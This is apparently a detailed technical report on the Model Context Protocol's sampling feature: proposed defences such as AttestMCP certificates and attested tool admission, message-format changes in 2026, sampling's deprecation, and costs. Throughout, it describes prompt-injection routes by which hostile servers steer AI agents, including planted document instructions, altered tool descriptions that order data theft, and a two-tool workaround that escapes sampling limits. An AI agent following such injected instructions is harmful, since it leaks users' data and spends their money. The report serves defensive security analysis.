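The summarising server's certificate could list `tools` and `sampling`. This would fill a gap in the original handshake, which gave servers no standard way to announce that they would send prompts to the model. A client would refuse sampling requests from a server whose certificate listed only `tools`, even if the client supports sampling for other servers. But a host can get the same protection without a certificate by keeping its own list of servers that may use sampling. The certificate mainly helps a user who has no basis for making such a list.

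In the proposed system, companies such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains would run certificate authorities and recognise each other's certificates. A commercial publisher would prove that it controls its domain. The maintainer of an open-source server would verify their identity and link the certificate to an account on a package registry, a site where developers download software. If an attacker took over such an account, the authority would aim to cancel the certificate within four hours.

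Most servers would have no certificate at first, so a client could be set to accept them with a warning, ask the user, or refuse them. A client would also remember which servers had presented certificates and warn the user if one later connected without its credentials. This warning does not help with a new server that has never claimed to support AttestMCP.

The reported median delay per message is 8.3 milliseconds when the client has to check a new certificate and 2.4 milliseconds afterwards. Both are small compared with the 500 to 2,000 milliseconds a model typically takes to answer.

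### The reported reduction in attacks

Maloyan and Namiot built AttestMCP as an addition to the client and repeated the tests.

| Attack | Ordinary MCP | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in a retrieved document | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool response | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Injection through sampling | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 52.8% | 12.4% |

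The reduction for sampling is large, but the researchers didn't test the four parts separately, so it can't be attributed to any one of them. They credit isolation and origin labels for the largest improvements. An origin label stops an attack only if someone or something acts on it. The client could show it to the user, who might refuse the request, or pass it to the model, which might be less likely to follow the prompt, but both depend on judgment. Alternatively, the client might have refused the hostile server because it lacked a suitable certificate, in which case the result is little guide to what would happen with a hostile server that has one.

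They also don't report how many legitimate sampling tasks still worked. A client that refused every sampling request would stop all these attacks and do better than AttestMCP on this measure, but it would also remove the feature.

A larger problem is that AttestMCP's reported attack and completion rates may come from different isolation settings. Maloyan and Namiot write that AttestMCP asks for the user's approval by default, and in their isolation experiment that rule left attack success at 31.7%. Yet the table gives 8.7% for attacks that spread between servers, the same as under strict separation. If the test used strict separation, the matching completion rate is 61.8%, so the 87.4% that they present as the extension's balance of security and usefulness does not belong with the 12.4% overall attack rate. If the test used approval, the 8.7% needs another explanation.

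Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), somewhat supports the first reading. Its list of defences includes "enforced isolation of cross-server transfer" but not approval. If approval replaced strict separation, the overall attack rate would rise by 2.3 points for every tenth of the scenarios that involve spread between servers.

The overall figure is also hard to reconcile with the four categories, because no mix of them that averages 52.8% before the defence averages the reported 12.4% after it. The lowest possible average after the defence is 13.8%, which results if 92% of the scenarios are manipulated tool responses and 8% involve spread between servers. Some scenarios may fall outside the four categories, or one of the figures may be wrong.

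In the thesis, Maloyan reports a fall from 53.7% to 12.4% for 847 scenarios. The new starting figure equals the simple average of the preprint's three categories other than sampling, but with AttestMCP those three average 13.8%, not 12.4%. The discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages, but it is small compared with a fall of about 40 points and doesn't change the conclusion that the defended client did much better.

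### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a certificate proves that someone with the authority's secret key approved the text and that no one has changed it since. The client can also check that the certificate has not expired. If the authority verified the name correctly, the name in the certificate belongs to whoever controls the domain or registry account. None of this shows that the server's code is safe or that its operator is honest.

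There are at least three ways for a certified server to be hostile:

- **Its author was hostile from the start.** An attacker can register a domain, prove that they control it and obtain a perfectly valid certificate.
- **An attacker took it over.** The stolen server keeps its name and its keys, so its messages pass every check until the authority cancels the certificate.
- **It changed after approval.** *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, describes a server that a security team audits and approves. Weeks later, an attacker replaces the description of its file-reading tool with one that includes instructions to steal data.

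Authenticated messages do not help in any of these cases, because the hostile server holds the key and can compute correct authentication codes. They protect against a third party who alters messages in transit, which is a real threat to some remote connections, but AttestMCP's main adversary is the server itself.

Certificates offer limited protection against misspelled package names and tampered software. Maloyan and Namiot examined 127 installation guides and identified four ways hostile servers reach users. They attributed the largest share, 34%, to packages with names almost identical to those of well-known servers, and 28% to tampering with software that a server depends on. The owner of `mcp-server-filesytem` could obtain a certificate for that exact name, and a user who missed the misspelling when installing the package would probably miss it in the certificate too. Tampered software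 would run inside a server with a genuine certificate.

A client can detect some changes to a tool by storing a hash of the description the user approved. If the description changes, the hash no longer matches, and the client can ask the user to approve the tool again. *MCP-38* recommends this check along with signed tool definitions. The hash check would catch the altered file-reading tool, but not a remote server that changes its code but keeps the same description.

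Signatures are still useful for accountability because they make it harder to impersonate a known publisher and let authorities withdraw approval from a server after an attack. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, note that browser-extension stores and package registries adopted stronger signing and publisher checks after attackers abused their openness. MCP could reasonably do the same. AttestMCP's designers accept that it does not stop an authorised server from supplying malicious content, and they attribute most of the remaining 12.4% to instructions in documents that servers retrieve legitimately.

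### Errors about sampling

The preprint is wrong about which side declares sampling. In MCP, the client declares it. Maloyan and Namiot show `sampling` in the list of capabilities that a server sends during the handshake, and describe an attack in which a server claims only `resources` and later sends a sampling request. *MCP Clients*, an independent reference page on modelcontextprotocol.info, lists sampling as a client capability in every revision since November 2024.

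The server in their example therefore does not exceed anything it has declared. The lack of any limit on individual servers is a weakness, but the researchers misdescribe how it arises.

They also analysed an old specification, so their analysis misses the stricter June 2025 rule on negotiated capabilities and the separate declarations for tools and context. They call the specification version 1.0 of December 2024, but MCP identifies its revisions by date and has none from that month.

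The paper's diagram of a sampling attack leaves out the user's review of the request, which the Model Context Protocol specification's diagram includes. The 67.2% success rate probably applies to a client that skips this recommended step, so it shouldn't be read as the rate for a client that shows every request to an attentive user.

The evidence that existing products don't label sampling requests is weaker still, because the Model Context Protocol client list shows Continue, like Claude Desktop and Cursor, without sampling support. In October 2026, modelcontextprotocol.info checked the makers' own documentation for five clients, including Cursor, and only VS Code's mentioned sampling.

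The versions in the preprint (Claude Desktop 1.2.3, Cursor 0.44 and Continue 0.9) probably never had the feature, although these later sources do not prove it. The alternative, that all three makers added the feature and then removed it, is much less likely. The products probably showed no label because they had no sampling requests to display.

### Admitting only attested servers

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes a narrower check. Metere works for Enclawed, which sells security software for AI agents, and he describes a component that the company's products already use. He wanted to let an agent use Google's mail, calendar and file servers without giving it every tool they offer.

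The check has four steps.

1. The host downloads a signed document from a fixed address on the server. The document names the server and gives the highest level of sensitive data that it is cleared to handle.
2. The host looks up the signing key in its own list of trusted keys. The key must not have expired, and the list must allow it to approve servers at that level.
3. The host verifies the signature, and checks that the level is high enough for the task and that the document is valid for this server's address.
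4. Before each tool call, the host compares the tool's name with a list of tools that the operator has approved for that server. It refuses any other name before it sends anything.

Enclawed has two editions. The stricter one refuses a server that fails these checks, while the open one warns and lets the host decide. Both record the decision in a log designed to reveal later tampering. The operator chooses which keys to trust, rather than a group of large vendors. This suits a company that can review its servers, but an ordinary user would have no obvious way to choose them.

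Step 4 is a structural control. If the operator approves only tools that search mail and create drafts, a prompt injection can't make the host call a tool that deletes the mailbox, however persuasive the text is. The approved tools can still do harm, because a model under an attacker's influence could search for password-reset messages and pass them to another approved tool.

Metere's own example needs only this last step. Google does not publish the signed document, so Enclawed skips the first three checks for Google's servers and relies on a signed file of its own. The example supports using lists of approved tools, but it doesn't show whether attestation by the server adds anything.

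| | AttestMCP | Metere's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for a server | Certificate authorities run by platform companies | Holders of keys that the operator trusts |
| What they certify | Identity and types of feature | Identity and a sensitivity level |
| Limit on tool use | Approval or separation when data crosses between servers | A fixed list of tools for each server |
| Sampling requests | Labels them with their origin | Has no specific rule |
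| Evidence | 847 attack scenarios on three models | 48 software tests and 41,403 generated inputs |
| Effect on ordinary tasks | Measured for the isolation rules only | Not measured |

Of the generated inputs, 27,025 were tool names designed to get past the list using invisible characters, misspellings and similar tricks. The other 14,378 were forged documents written by Llama 3.2, a small language model, and the host rejected every one. Metere also ran the system against Google's live mail server, where it allowed an approved tool and blocked an unapproved one.

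These results show that the software follows its rules, but they do not measure how often attacks on an agent succeed. A program that accepts only exact matches should reject 27,025 names that are not on its list, and a model without the secret key has practically no chance of forging a signature. Metere makes the same point and does not present the result as a probability that an attack will fail. The handwritten tests were probably more informative because they exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted a valid document from the wrong address.

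Metere states that an admitted server can still misbehave within the tools the operator has approved, and that the check doesn't detect a server that changes its tools during a session. The check would not have stopped Unit 42's hidden story either, since the operator would have approved the summarising tool and the request for the story came through sampling. To cover such requests, the operator's list would also need to specify whether each server may use sampling and how many tokens it may use.

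## Spring and summer 2026: server requests confined to the client's own calls

AttestMCP and Metere's admission check control which servers may connect and what they may do, but neither limits when a connected server may send a sampling request. MCP's maintainers addressed timing in two proposals, which the Model Context Protocol index dates to February 2026. SEP-2260 requires every sampling request to belong to a request the client has already made. SEP-2322 changes the message format so that a server cannot send a sampling request outside a client's request. Both became part of the 28 July 2026 revision.

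### An end to spontaneous requests

Under the November 2025 revision, a client could open an HTTP stream on which the server could send requests unrelated to anything the client had asked for. If a user called the summarising server once in the afternoon and the client left the stream open, the server could still send prompts to the model at three in the morning.

SEP-2260, a Model Context Protocol proposal, forbids this. A server may request sampling only while it processes a request from the client, such as a tool call, a resource read or a request for a prompt template. The same rule covers elicitation and roots. The proposal gives four reasons:

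- **Simpler connections.** Software no longer has to keep a channel open in case the server wants to start an exchange.
- **Fewer surprises.** Users can understand that a request appears because they started something.
- **Better-informed decisions.** The client knows which operation the request serves, so it can better judge whether to answer.
- **Little disruption.** A scan of GitHub found only one repository that used the forbidden pattern. It belonged to the proposal's author and contained a contrived example.

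The scan is reasonable evidence that the rule would break little public code, but it could not cover private servers. Most clients did not support sampling, so servers had few chances to make such requests, which may also explain the lack of examples. For servers that ask for input immediately after connecting, the proposal advises developers to wait for a relevant call, which suggests that its author expected a few such servers to exist.

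The proposal rejects a separate capability, `sampling.standalone`, that would have let clients accept spontaneous requests, on the grounds that it would add complexity for a use with no known demand and contradict the intended design. The security case against the option is weak, since clients that did not declare it would have had the same protection. The engineering case is stronger, because even a rarely used option would have required a permanent channel from server to client.

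The rule is hard to enforce on its own because SEP-2260 adds no field linking a sampling request to a particular call. SEP-2260 recommends (SHOULD) that a client return an error if it has no associated request outstanding, but a hostile server could wait until any call was open and then send any request.

### Multi round-trip requests, message by message

SEP-2322 makes the link explicit by putting the sampling request inside the server's reply to the call. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman, 2026) describes the exchange, which works as follows for the lease.

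1. The client calls `summarize_file` with the path `lease.pdf`.
2. The server reads the file and returns a result marked `input_required`. It contains a sampling request under a label that the server chose, such as `summary`. It may also contain a state token, a string in which the server records what it will need later. This result ends the call.
3. The client should show the sampling request to the user. It then runs the model on the prompt.
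4. The client calls `summarize_file` again with the same arguments, the model's answer and an exact copy of the token.
5. The server returns the finished summary, marked `complete`, or another result marked `input_required`.

The message in step 4 might look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "summarize_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "lease.pdf" },
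    "inputResponses": {
      "summary": {
        "role": "assistant",
        "content": { "type": "text", "text": "The lease runs for two years..." },
        "model": "example-model",
        "stopReason": "endTurn"
      }
    },
    "requestState": "v1.8fK2x...",
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "sampling": {} }
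    }
  }
}
```

The final specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, allows a server to ask for input only in reply to tool calls, resource reads and requests for prompt templates. A client can therefore connect to a server and list its tools without giving the server a chance to use the model.

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines a request as a message from the client to the server, so a server has no valid message for starting an exchange. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the client in the official TypeScript library also drops any request that the server sends on a connection using the new revision.

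### Scaling and security

Roth and colleagues mainly wanted to make remote servers cheaper to run. A busy service runs many copies of a server behind a load balancer, a program that distributes incoming requests among them. In the old design, copy A could request input and the answer could arrive at copy B, which had no record of the request. Operators had to give all copies shared storage or keep sending each client to the same copy. If a person had to answer, copy A might have to wait days. With the new pattern, the repeated call contains what the server needs to continue, so any copy can finish the job.

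The security section of SEP-2322 covers only the danger to the server from clients that tamper with the state token. The protection it gives users from hostile servers is largely a side effect. SEP-2260 did list security among its reasons, but only the new message format removed the channel. The emphasis on scaling may also explain why neither proposal limits how much of the model's time a server can use.

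Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the release candidate, says that a user is "never prompted out of nowhere". This is true in that every prompt now follows a call from the client. But the model initiates most tool calls, and a program running overnight makes them with no user present. Unit 42's three attacks would also still be possible, since each began when the user asked for a summary.

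A hostile server may be able to regain the old channel by pretending not to support the new revision. In the TypeScript library's automatic mode, the client tests for the new revision and falls back to the old handshake if it does not recognise the server as modern. By default, the library uses the old handshake without testing. In the Python library, the same handler answers sampling requests under both revisions, as Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains.

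A client can avoid this downgrade by accepting only the new revision, but then it can't use any older server. Refusing sampling on old connections seems a better compromise, because older servers can still offer ordinary tools.

### A declaration on every request

The July revision also removes the opening handshake. *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) proposed that the client declare its capabilities on every request, and that servers MUST NOT infer them from earlier requests. This was again meant to help with scaling, since the copy of the server that receives a tool call may not have received the handshake.

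A client can use the declaration to vary permission by call. It could declare `sampling` when it calls `summarize_file` and omit it when it calls another tool on the same server. It could also stop declaring `sampling` once the server has used up its budget or the user has left. The 2024 handshake did not allow either of these. Hefner and Roth define the declaration as covering "this specific request", which leaves room for this use, though they do not present it as a permission system.

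The official libraries do not make it especially easy to allow sampling on some requests but not others. In the Ruby library, the developer supplies the capabilities when the client connects, according to the Model Context Protocol client guide *Multi-Round-Trip Results*. The TypeScript library attaches the declaration to each request automatically. A developer may therefore need two client objects for the same server, one with a sampling handler and one without.

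A client that omits a declaration can still answer that kind of request if it has a handler for it. The Model Context Protocol specification forbids a server to include a kind of request that the client has not declared, but it does not require the client to check. The client should therefore compare each embedded request with what it declared for that call.

A server that cannot process a call without sampling MUST return the error -32021, named `MissingRequiredClientCapability`. The error lists the missing capabilities, and over HTTP its status is 400 Bad Request. The summarising server does not need to return the error if it can use its own algorithm. The client should not automatically add `sampling` and try again, because a hostile server could then obtain permission by claiming to need it.

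The Model Context Protocol specification also lets users configure a client to omit its name and version. That makes it a little harder for a hostile server to single out programs that do not show prompts to the user.

### How well this limits frequency

The client now starts every exchange and can end it by not repeating the call. Under the specification, servers are not to assume that a client will supply the input or try again. A server that no client calls cannot use the model, which is a real improvement on allowing servers to send requests for hours without being called.

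A single call can still lead to many runs of the model:

model runs = calls × rounds per call × sampling requests per round

This treats the rounds as equal in size. The client controls the number of calls and can cap the rounds, but the server decides how many sampling requests to put in each result. The specification sets no maximum for rounds or requests and explicitly allows a server to ask for input repeatedly. In *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Körbächer (2026) warns that "nothing in the protocol stops a server from returning input_required forever". He advises server developers to count the rounds in the state token and stop at a sensible limit, but a hostile developer will ignore this advice.

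The official Python, TypeScript and Ruby client libraries stop after ten rounds by default, and developers can change the number. The TypeScript and Ruby libraries also have a limit of eight rounds for new-style servers that serve older clients, but that limit runs on the server, so it catches only mistakes.

A limit on rounds is a poor substitute for a limit on requests, because one result can contain many requests. The tool that summarises a long manual could request summaries of all 30 sections in one result and the combined summary in the next, making 31 requests in two rounds. A hostile server could put twenty of the earlier 48-cent requests in each of ten rounds, for a total of 200 requests and a bill of $96 from one tool call. The libraries' guides describe no cap on the number of requests in a result.

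The default limit is a bigger problem for the debugging tool. It would stop the tool about halfway through its twenty rounds, even though all twenty cost only a little over $2. The tool cannot combine rounds because each depends on the last. The client still needs a budget in tokens or money, and a developer who has one can safely allow more rounds.

The new format makes such a budget easier to apply. Each sampling request arrives inside the reply to a particular call, so the client knows which tool to count it against. The 2025 format did not identify the tool.

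### Automatic answers and the user's review

By default, the client libraries answer the embedded requests and repeat the call automatically. The Model Context Protocol guide for Python describes the intermediate rounds as "invisible to the caller", meaning the part of the program that requested the tool, not the user. The developer's sampling handler still runs for every request and can show the user the prompt and the answer. But if the handler sends prompts straight to the model, ten rounds can run without anyone seeing them.

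Developers can switch off the automation and write the loop themselves. The Python guide suggests doing so to log every request, refuse certain kinds or set a time limit for the whole exchange. A client with its own loop could also show the user all the requests in a round together, with the tool's name and an estimated cost. The user would then make one decision for the manual instead of thirty, though few users would read all thirty prompts.

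Unlike an answer to an elicitation request, a sampling answer has no field to show that the user declined. The specification requires the client to produce all the requested input before it repeats the call, and it recommends that the server ask again for anything necessary that is missing. A client whose user rejects a sampling prompt will therefore usually have to abandon the call. If the user rejects the last of the manual's thirty prompts, the other 29 answers may be wasted after the user has paid for them.

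### Repeated work and the state token

Honest servers have to do more work under the new pattern. The Ruby library runs the tool's code again from the start on each retry, according to Model Context Protocol's server guide, *Multi-Round-Trip Results*. The summarising server may read the lease twice, which does no harm. But a tool that sends an email before it requests sampling could send it twice, unless its developer records the completed step. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that this way of programming is "less appealing" than a function that waits for an answer.

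The client also resends the original arguments each time. This adds little data if the argument is a file path, but much more if it is a whole document.

Each retry contains only the answers from the latest round, so the debugging tool has to keep its earlier fixes in the state token or in its own storage. If it loses them, it may have to request them from the model again at the user's expense.

Because the token passes through the client, the server must treat it as something an attacker may have changed. Körbächer gives the example of a token that records a plan to delete files `a`, `b` and `c` once the user has confirmed. A malicious client changes the token so that the confirmation step appears complete and the target is `/etc/passwd`, a system file. A server that doesn't verify the token then deletes that file without the user's confirmation.

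To prevent this, the server can add a code computed from the token with a secret key, and reject any token whose code does not match. The Model Context Protocol specification requires such protection whenever the token influences authorisation, access to resources or business logic. It also recommends tying the token to the user and the original request and giving it a short expiry time. A valid token may still work more than once, so a server that handles payments, for example, needs to record the tokens it has accepted.

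The Python library's standard server encrypts and checks tokens by default, while the Ruby library does so only if the developer supplies a key. Python's default key exists only in one running process, so a service with several copies must give them all the same key. Otherwise, a retry that reaches a different copy fails, even though the new pattern is meant to let any copy handle it.

Python's tokens also expire after ten minutes by default, and the limit resets with each round. If the user takes longer than that to review a prompt, the server rejects the retry and the client has to start again, which can mean paying for the same answer twice.

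### The loss of background requests

A server that watches an error log might ask the model to explain each new fault as it appears. Under the July revision, it has to wait for the client's next call, by which time the fault may be hours old, or have its own access to a model, which the maintainers now recommend for new servers anyway.

MCP's optional Tasks extension, which supports long-running work, restores part of what the server loses. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the client checks on a task with `tasks/get` and supplies any input the task needs with `tasks/update`. The log server could therefore run as a task for as long as the client keeps checking, but a client's call has to start it.

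A hostile server can keep asking for input for as long as a task runs, which may be all night, and a limit designed for the rounds of an ordinary tool call may not cover those requests. The client declares whether it supports the extension, but the server decides which calls become tasks. A client that supports both tasks and sampling should therefore give each task its own limit, or leave the extension undeclared when it calls a server it does not trust.

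## July 2026 onwards: sampling deprecated and model calls moved to the server

MCP's maintainers deprecated sampling in the revision of 28 July 2026. It still works, but new programs should not adopt it, and the maintainers advise servers that need a language model to call a provider themselves. A client that doesn't support sampling already protects its users from attacks that depend on it.

### The reasons in SEP-2577

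On 14 April 2026, Van Gent proposed deprecating sampling, roots and a feature for sending log messages to the client in SEP-2577, *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (2026). Core contributors had met and identified these features as having the "weakest adoption-to-complexity ratio".

His case against sampling is mostly practical. Few clients support it, although it has existed since November 2024. To support it properly, a developer has to build human approval, model selection, security checks and, since November 2025, tool loops. A server can instead call a provider directly, which lets its author choose the model and its settings and stream the answer.

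The evidence for low adoption is the community's list of clients, which gives VS Code the same weight as a hobby project. The maintainers have no shared data on how often people use each feature, and SEP-2596, the Model Context Protocol policy on retiring features, lists this gap among its open questions. Low adoption may also have sustained itself, since server authors had little reason to use a feature that most clients lacked, and with few servers using it, client developers had little reason to add it.

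If complexity was the obstacle, the maintainers could have kept a smaller version of sampling with one prompt and one text answer, which is all the summarising server needs. Van Gent doesn't discuss this option. It would have saved less work than it seems, because it would still need approval, a choice of model and limits on use.

He considers making sampling an extension, an optional addition to the protocol. He rejects this because libraries would have to treat sampling as absent unless a program had the extension, and to do so across several protocol versions. The same revision moved Tasks into an extension, so such a move is possible. But Tasks was still experimental, and the move brought breaking changes, according to the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development.

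### How long sampling will last

Under SEP-2596, every feature is active, deprecated or removed. A deprecated feature stays in the specification for at least twelve months after the release of the revision that deprecates it. The maintainers may then remove it while preparing a release, without a further proposal, or leave it in place for years.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), sampling can be removed no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. In November 2026 the maintainers announced on the Model Context Protocol blog that they would generally publish revisions on the last Tuesday of March and September, so the earliest removal date is probably 28 September 2027.

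| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July 2026 | A revision deprecates sampling |
| 30 March 2027 | Next planned revision, which still has to include sampling |
| 28 July 2027 | The twelve-month minimum ends |
| 28 September 2027 | First planned revision that could leave sampling out |

Sampling therefore has about fourteen months from its deprecation, unless the maintainers use an exception for security emergencies. The exception shortens the minimum to ninety days, which ended on 26 October 2026, so in principle the maintainers could remove sampling in March. This seems unlikely, because the exception requires a published security advisory or known attacks on real users, and no way to reduce the risk while the feature stays. A client can already stop attacks through sampling by refusing the requests.

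A new proposal could also restore sampling if it explained what had changed since the deprecation. In late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol's proposal index listed no accepted or final proposal to restore sampling, remove it sooner or make it an extension.

After sampling is removed from the specification, two programs can still use it if they agree on an older revision that includes it. The official libraries may keep the sampling code for as long as they support such a revision.

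### Which connections still carry sampling

Van Gent wrote that deprecation would not change the messages programs exchange. That is correct for SEP-2577 alone, but the same revision adopted multi round-trip requests, which removed the channel for standalone sampling requests. Updating a library may therefore stop old code from working on new connections.

| Revision in use | Standalone sampling request | Sampling request inside a reply to a call |
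|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 or earlier | Works, if the client supports sampling | Not part of the revision |
| 28 July 2026 | Fails, because there is no channel for it | Works, if the client declares sampling |
| A later revision without sampling | Not available | Not available |

The official guides give conflicting advice about how to replace deprecated sampling requests. The register of deprecated features and the Model Context Protocol guide for TypeScript tell tool authors to call a model provider. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a guide for Python, tells them to replace standalone requests with requests inside a reply. Those are still sampling requests, so an author who follows the Python guide will have to rewrite the tool again if the maintainers remove sampling.

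The Python library shows a warning when a program uses a deprecated method. Its developers chose a type that Python displays by default, because programmers often miss the usual kind. The Ruby library warns developers whose clients declare sampling on a connection that uses the July revision. These warnings reach only developers who use an official library, so someone who relies on a summarising tool may learn of the change only when the tool fails.

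### One summary, two arrangements

Suppose the summarising server's developer follows the maintainers' advice. The TypeScript guide describes the switch as a change to one line of the tool's code, the line that requests the summary. The developer also needs an account with a model provider, and the roles of everyone involved change.

| | The client runs the model (sampling) | The server calls a provider |
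|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key? | The host | The server |
| Who pays? | The user | The server's author, unless the user supplies a key |
| Who chooses the model? | The client, with hints from the server | The author |
| Who sees the prompt? | The server, the client and the provider, and the user if the client shows it | The server and the provider |
| Who receives the text of the lease? | The server and the user's provider | The server and the author's provider |
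| Who can cap the tokens? | The client | The author, and the provider through limits on the account |

Paying for model calls may be the author's first problem. Summarizing a 5,000-token lease in 400 tokens costs 2.8 cents at the earlier prices. If users request 10,000 summaries a day, the author pays $280 a day, or about $8,400 a month. Someone who gives the tool away can't keep paying that, and will probably charge for it, use a cheaper model or ask users for their own keys.

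Paying for model calls gives the author a reason to keep prompts short, which sampling did not. The author also now needs the rate limit, because a user or a model stuck calling the same tool can waste the author's tokens. The July revision helps by requiring HTTP requests to name the tool in a header, so a rate limiter can count calls without reading the messages (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Calls vary in size, though, so the author still needs a limit on tokens.

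The key causes more trouble when the server runs on the user's machine. The author can't safely put a key inside the program, because anyone who installs the program could extract and use it. The author can instead move the model call to a computer they control, but then the program has to send that computer a lease it used to read locally.

The other way is for the user to supply the key. This restores the user's choice of provider, but the server can use the key for anything the provider permits, with no client in between. A hostile server would gain more from this than from sampling, where a client can refuse a request. The user can reduce the danger by creating a separate key for each server and, if the provider allows it, setting a low spending limit on each key.

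When a server calls a model directly, the client receives a finished summary and also cannot tell whether the server used a model, which one, or what the prompt contained. An employer that has approved only one provider for confidential documents has to rely on the server author's description of where the server sends them.

A client can still decide whether a remote server gets the file. In November 2026 the maintainers published a draft extension for file transfers that requires the host to get the user's approval before it sends a file, or permission from a policy if no user is present. But the host gets this approval before it knows the upload address, and the maintainers warn on the Model Context Protocol blog that a malicious server could name an address it controls. They recommend a list of permitted addresses. Even with such a list, the approval covers only the transfer to the server,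 which can then pass the text on to any provider.

### The claim that removal improves security

Van Gent calls deprecation "net positive" for security because sampling exposes users to prompt injection and data theft. He adds that deprecation introduces no new security concerns.

Removing sampling most clearly protects the user's tokens. Without it, a server can't send its own prompt to the model and keep the answer out of the conversation, as Unit 42's server could have done with its hidden story. Removal also prevents leaks from conversation history or other servers' tools that a client has added to a sampling request.

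Prompt injection is a weaker argument for removing sampling, because a server can still plant instructions in its tool results. Removing it also doesn't protect the lease from a hostile server, which could always copy the file to its own computer if it had network access.

That condition matters because a local server that uses sampling can work without a network connection. The user can run it in a sandbox that blocks everything except the MCP connection, so all the data it sends out passes through the client. A server that calls a provider directly needs network access. The sandbox could allow only the provider's address, but a hostile server could still send the lease to its own account with that provider, and the sandbox would let it through as ordinary traffic to a permitted address.

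The claim that there are no new concerns is true of the deprecation notice but not of the migration it recommends, which puts keys on more servers and gives some of them network access they did not need before. The overall effect depends on the user. Someone who installs unfamiliar servers in a client that approves sampling after one prompt is probably safer without the feature. A company that runs its servers in sandboxes and enforces a token budget in its own client may well be worse off. Removing sampling eliminates no risk for users of the many clients that never supported it, and these users already depend on servers that call providers directly.

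### The case for keeping sampling

Much of the case for sampling comes from small developers' product documentation, which does not respond to SEP-2577. For example, cappylab describes a server with tools that summarise chat messages, assess their tone and flag possible threats. It argues that paying for a second LLM is wasteful because "the client already has an LLM the user paid for and trusts".

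Documentation on cynarski.dev recommends sampling for "smart" servers that a developer ships to many users, because sampling uses each user's own model, policy and quota, and leaves the developer no secrets to manage. According to the documentation, a direct call is faster because the request makes one less trip. But if the user cancels a tool call, the sampling request stops as well, whereas with a direct call the client can only ask the server to stop.

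The same page lists as an advantage that sampling "works in any host the user has", but it did not work in most of the clients on the community's list. Authors who wanted to reach most users therefore already needed an alternative, and many will lose little by dropping sampling.

The argument is stronger for people who run a model on their own computer. If the client supports sampling, every server can use the local model without special code, and the lease never has to leave the machine. A server that makes direct calls can also use a local model if its author lets the user set the address. This setting is often easy to add because many programs that run local models accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's service. But the user still has to configure each server separately. Someone with ten servers has to change ten settings to switch models, and any server they miss may keep sending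 documents to the old provider.

Sampling let the host apply one decision about providers to every server. SEP-2577 offers no replacement for that. It lists the server author's full control over the model as a benefit of direct calls, but the user used to have that control.

### What a server can still ask of the model

A server can send text to the user's model without sampling. Trail of Bits found that a tool description can influence the model before it calls any tool. The client can decline sampling by not declaring the `sampling` capability, but it cannot decline tool descriptions altogether because the model needs them to use the tools. It can only refuse particular tools or check their descriptions.

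Honest authors can use this route too. The summarising server could return the text of the lease as its result and let the main model write the summary. No one needs a new key, the user's chosen provider runs the model, and the model's context already includes the fact that the user may move out in March. For a short document this is probably the best replacement for sampling, although SEP-2577 doesn't mention it.

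It works badly for long documents. The 150,000-token manual would become part of the conversation, and the client would have to send it again with each later message, at 60 cents each time without a discount for repeated input. A 1,000-token summary would cost less than half a cent. Instructions hidden in the manual would also reach a model that has access to the user's messages and every server's tools, whereas a sampling run normally has access to neither.

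A server can even recreate much of sampling with a second tool. It would take three steps.

1. The model calls `summarize_file`, and the server returns the text of the file with a request to summarise it and pass the summary to `save_summary`.
2. The model writes the summary as an argument of a call to `save_summary`.
3. The client sends the call, and the server receives the model's text.

To the client, these are two ordinary tool calls. The server has written a prompt and received the answer, but the model that followed the prompt had access to the whole conversation. If that conversation is 20,000 tokens long, the extra call adds about 8 cents in input costs. The server can't set `maxTokens`, and the client may ask the user before each call, so this method is slower and easier to notice than sampling if the server is hostile. But a client that counts only sampling requests would not detect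 it. A limit on tool calls per turn would catch it, as would a token budget that covers the main conversation.

Some developers may choose this design simply because sampling is going away and they can't afford a model. Their users would have less isolation than sampling gave them.

### Interfaces and events from servers

MCP Apps, an extension proposed in November 2025, lets servers supply interactive interfaces. The summarising server, for example, might show the lease with a button beside each clause. According to the AI Alliance, actions in these interfaces use MCP's ordinary message format and go through the same security and auditing processes as other interactions. A host can therefore record a tool call triggered by a button and ask the user to approve it.

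The server writes the button labels, though, and a button marked "Show the termination clause" could start a different call, so an approval prompt should describe the call itself. A host also has to decide whether an interface may add text to the conversation or ask the model for an answer. Allowing this gives the server back much of what it loses without sampling. A host that supports it should keep the permission off by default, mark the text as the server's and count the model's work toward that server's usage limit.

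The maintainers are also working on restoring servers' ability to start an exchange. Their August 2026 roadmap, published on the Model Context Protocol blog, includes events that a server can send without a client request, and by late November the index of proposals listed an events extension as final. The server that watches an error log could then report a fault when it happens. A host might run the model in response to an event, even though an event is not a sampling request. A server that sends an event every minute for eight hours overnight could then cause 480 model runs, so such a host needs to limit how many runs each server's events can start.
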